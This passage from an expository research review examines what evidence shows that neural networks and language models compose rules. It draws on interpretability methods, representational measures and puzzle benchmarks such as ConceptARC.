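When the models write code, they have to combine the operations correctly only once, and the computer does the repetition. A program with a loop can handle 255 terms as easily as 15. The high scores with code are good evidence that these models can express the rule in general form, but not that the networks themselves can apply it at any depth.

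## What evidence would show that a network has learned to compose?

The best evidence would show both that a network answers reliably on many kinds of new combination and that changing one part of its internal state changes the answer as the rule predicts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes a 2024 survey in which researchers who study compositionality were divided over whether behavioural tests are enough, but agreed that current ways of examining a network's representations are not enough.

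### Behaviour or mechanism?

One argument for relying on behaviour is that we already judge people by it. Nobody has found the rule for "push book" in a brain, yet parents credit a child with the rule because of what the child does with new words. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites evidence that people also use heuristics that depart from symbolic rules, so requiring tidy internal symbols might rule out people too. A second argument is that a network that handles every new combination correctly, however researchers vary the test, already does what anyone wanted composition for.

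The opposing argument is that researchers can only run a finite number of tests, and different mechanisms can produce the same results on all of them. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research. Psychologists tested whether animals understand "same" and "different" by showing them a pair of items and asking them to choose another pair with the same relation. Some animals solved the task by responding only to how much variety a set of items contained. There is no reason to expect such an animal to succeed with any other relation, so knowing the mechanism helps predict which tasks the animal will fail.

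He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built an extreme case. One of their small networks has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but both respond to every input with the same output probabilities after a certain delay. No number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them, whereas recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. (The match holds only at that delay, so a different behavioural test might also have worked.)

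Suppose a network answers every test correctly but has tangled features, with no separate pattern for "push" or "book". Someone who relies on behaviour would conclude that it composes. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis would disagree, because they also require reusable features and an internal rule for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, as Vegner and colleagues describe it, implies that the network must have systematic representations that nobody has found yet. If researchers could show that it had no such representations, Vegner and colleagues think the network would overcome the 1988 challenge.

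A tangled representation is little evidence that a network has not learned to compose, because the parts may be recoverable with the right tool, as they are in van Gelder's number code for formulas. Behavioural and mechanistic evidence also depend on each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the division between them misleading, because researchers need behavioural data to work out which mechanism to look for.

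Willkomm and colleagues consider the strongest evidence of composition to be an explicit grammar that is recovered from a network's internal state and can account for its answers. They note that researchers have so far traced only circuits for individual tasks, such as applying one function. Their own experiment shows how behaviour can guide the search for a grammar. The networks saw "dax" only in longer phrases, which together implied that it stood for two colours. They reproduced all of these examples but gave a single colour when asked for "dax" by itself. No consistent grammar fits both responses, so it is unclear whether the networks store a meaning for "dax" at all.

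### Reading out an intermediate result

If a network solves a two-step problem by composing the steps, the intermediate result should appear in its middle layers. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for this in Llama 3 3B, a small language model, using problems such as finding the opposite of a word and then translating that opposite into Spanish. For "bogus", "authentic" should appear before "auténtico". They used the logit lens, which shows what word the activations at each layer would produce if the network stopped there. The logit lens needs no training, unlike a probe, which is a small model trained to predict an attribute from a network's activations.

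The opposite appeared before the Spanish word, but when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, there was no sign of the director. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate result's signal accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. In 82% of the examples the model got right, this signal was either clear or almost absent, so the model seems to have two ways of reaching a right answer.

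The direct route was more common when a single fixed shift could turn the representation of the input into that of the answer, so the model may have learned "film to birth year" as one association. When the logit lens does not detect the director, the model could also be storing it in a form the lens cannot read, although a second method gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether the route through the intermediate result works better on new combinations.

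A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues decoded a task's hidden variables from a Transformer's activations, but the Transformer still failed on new combinations of those variables. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

The grid puzzles of Mondorf and colleagues suggest a similar gap. They measured how often a puzzle's representation was closer to that of another puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Qwen3.5-27B peaked at 73.4%, and still reached 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. A small model trained from scratch reached 86.2%, but it solved all ten test grids in only 2% of the puzzles, compared with 23% for Qwen.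 The comparison is rough, because the small model learned a separate representation for each puzzle during training. Even so, it shows that well-organised representations do not guarantee reliable answers.

### Does a change of attribute always shift activations the same way?

Suppose a network represents a red sphere as (1, 0), a red cube as (1, 2) and a blue sphere as (4, 0). Changing the red sphere to a cube adds (0, 2). If the same shift works for blue objects, a blue cube is (4, 2), and the network can represent one even if its training included none. If a blue cube is (6, 0) instead, the effect of "cube" depends on the colour. Parallelism measures how consistent such shifts are. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) applies this measure to brain scans and artificial networks, and presents parallel shifts as a possible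 basis for composition in both people and networks.

*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) tested the idea with Transformers trained on pictures of objects and their descriptions. Some pairs of shape and colour were missing from the training data. The supplement to *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* lists how often the models named the shape correctly:

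| Colours in training | Seen pairs, new pictures | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

With three shapes, random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time. The model trained on eight colours did far worse, apparently because it predicted a shape that had appeared with the colour in training, much as Ahn and colleagues' video models predicted the verb from the object.

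Models with more parallel shifts did better on held-out pairs, with a correlation of 0.73. This does not show that parallelism caused the improvement, because more varied colours could have produced both. A better test would change the representations without changing the training data. Parallelism also suits only some rules. If each attribute always adds the same shift, the representation is a sum of its parts, but some tasks, such as XOR, require the parts to interact.

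*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) uses a broader measure called homomorphism error, which measures how well the representation of a phrase can be derived from those of its parts. In experiments that added noise to SCAN-like data, this error accounted for 73% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. The parallelism study's correlation of 0.73 corresponds to about 53%. Such results may not carry over to other tasks. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, cites earlier work in which no existing internal measure could predict how a model behaved.

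### Swapping one part of the internal state

An intervention can show whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. For example, a language model should complete "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to" with "Anna". If the second "Tom" is changed to "Anna", the answer should be "Tom". In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on both prompts, copy some of its activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes to "Tom". If it usually does, those activations carry the information that decides the answer.

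He and colleagues did this with ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that could change the answer more than 90% of the time. Two models needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. The smallest set found in the last model had five.

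The mechanism also changed within a single run. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% for most of training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head could change the answer fell from 93% to 29%. A network can therefore use different mechanisms at nearly the same accuracy. The experiment does not show which mechanism generalises better, because it did not test held-out combinations.

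It also shows where the answer passes through the network, but not how the network computes it. A more informative intervention would copy only the pattern for the action from a run on "lift cup" into a run on "push book". If the network represents the action separately, the output should be UP, BOOK. The swap would also have to work for pairs held out of training. Even then, as Willkomm and colleagues note, an intervention can succeed without revealing the mechanism the network normally uses.

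Small samples can mislead as well. He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts supported claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. They also worked out how many interventions a reliable claim needs. To show that a set of heads succeeds more often than a threshold τ, with at most a 5% risk of a false claim, the average number must be at least

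ln(20) / [p × ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))]

where p is the true success rate. With a threshold of 90%, this comes to about 180 interventions if the true rate is 95%, but about 5,200 if it is 91%.

### How short a rule describes the activations?

Probes and parallelism scores require researchers to decide in advance which parts to look for. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, proposed a definition that does not. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let Z be a network's activations for many inputs. The definition assumes that the shortest program for Z writes a "sentence" of symbols for each input and then turns the sentences into activations by a fixed rule. If W stands for the sentences, then

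C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

K(Z) is the length of the whole program. K(Z | W) is the length of the rule and any corrections to its output, which are the parts that remain once the sentences are known. Compositionality, C, is high when the activations can express a lot but follow from a short rule.

For example, suppose each sentence has four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and stands for 40 activations of eight bits each. For 100,000 random sentences, the calculation looks like this:

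| How sentences map to activations | Bits for the sentences | Bits for the rule | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence has its own arbitrary activations | 1.33 million | 3.2 million | 1.4 |
| Each symbol always supplies the same ten activations | 1.33 million | 800 | about 1,660 |

The first rule is a lookup table with 10,000 entries, while the second needs only ten. (The calculation leaves out the short piece of code that looks up and joins the entries, and the exact values of C depend on the number of sentences.)

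The rule can be any short program, so van Gelder's number code would count as compositional. Tangled features, which a simple probe cannot separate, therefore need not score badly. But nobody can calculate C exactly, because that would require searching every possible program. Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition on artificial representations they had generated themselves, so they knew the rules. They outlined a way to estimate C for other representations but left the details to future work. The definition also describes only the activations, not what the network does with them.

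Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, later applied similar ideas to data. They measure how much the best description of a whole adds to the best descriptions of its parts. For instance, if two programs each contain the same long block of code once, turning the block into a reusable function is worthwhile only when the programs are joined. This measure could help researchers choose training data, but it does not test whether a network has learned the structure.

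### Right answers with the wrong rule

Language models can also state the rule they used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC, which resemble ARC puzzles but each focus on a simple concept such as "above and below". The models had to produce the output grid and explain the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

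In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 found the colours that appeared least often, sorted their number codes and returned the second smallest. This gave the correct answer, although the codes were only arbitrary labels.

| Model | Correct grids, puzzles as text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, puzzles as pictures | Intended rule stated, puzzles as pictures |
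|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73% right. About 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The researchers could not classify the rules for another 19%, so the true figure could be as high as 26%, which makes the difference between people and models less certain than it looks.

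With pictures, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Accuracy alone would therefore have underestimated their grasp of the rules in this format and overestimated it in the other.

A model's explanation may not describe how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, but a model could also find the answer first and then produce a rule that fits it. The explanations also varied when the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, and each model's rules received the same classification every time on only about 55% of those puzzles. An unintended rule can still be compositional. Claude's rule for the middle colour combined counting, sorting and selecting, although these were not the parts the puzzle's designers had in mind.

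### When nobody knows what was in the training data

Researchers cannot calculate concept distance or compound divergence without access to a model's training set. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they train themselves. They can still test weaker claims about other models with new tasks or altered versions of old ones.

Mondorf and colleagues compared the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, with their new ones. Eight reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the old puzzles and 31.2% on the new. Some of the models may have seen the old puzzles in training, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the new puzzles show counts as stripes drawn over the grid, which may be a less familiar format. A new puzzle can also require a function the model already knows.

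New tasks are more informative when researchers can make several versions of each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model, solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%. If its successes had been unrelated, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles, given its average accuracy of 63.5%. This suggests that it had a reliable rule for some puzzles, but only part of a rule, or an unreliable one, for many others.

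Another approach is to change a detail of the task that should not affect accuracy. In preliminary experiments with ARC and its successor, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had become too dependent on the usual number codes for colours. A drop in accuracy after such a change is good evidence that a model relies on a familiar format, but steady accuracy is weaker evidence of composition because a shortcut may still work after the change, as the text-only models' results with image captions showed.

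Researchers can also test the parts and the whole separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models failed a two-step problem after getting both steps right on their own. The failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 39% for the largest (405 billion weights), and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Such failures are evidence against reliable composition, whatever the training data contained. A success is harder to interpret, because the model may have seen the combined fact in training.

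Putting the facts in the prompt makes it clearer which facts a model has available. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), every model combined two facts correctly 100% of the time when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% of the time when it had to recall them. With six facts in the prompt, accuracy fell to between 4% and 29%. The models could evidently combine facts, but not reliably in longer chains.

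By late 2026, large models had proved open mathematical conjectures, and proof-checking programs had verified some of the proofs. No proof of these conjectures existed before, so the models cannot have copied one from their training data. A proof also has many steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. These proofs are strong evidence that such models can combine known results and methods in new ways, and better evidence than a high score on a benchmark that allows shortcuts.

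The proofs are weaker evidence of systematicity, because a published proof does not show how many attempts failed or whether the model would have proved a slightly different conjecture. A model can also write out its reasoning and discard steps that don't work, so it may find a proof without being able to combine the same ideas reliably in a single pass. To test for systematicity, researchers could write variants of a solved problem that require the same methods in a different arrangement, and record how often the model solves them.
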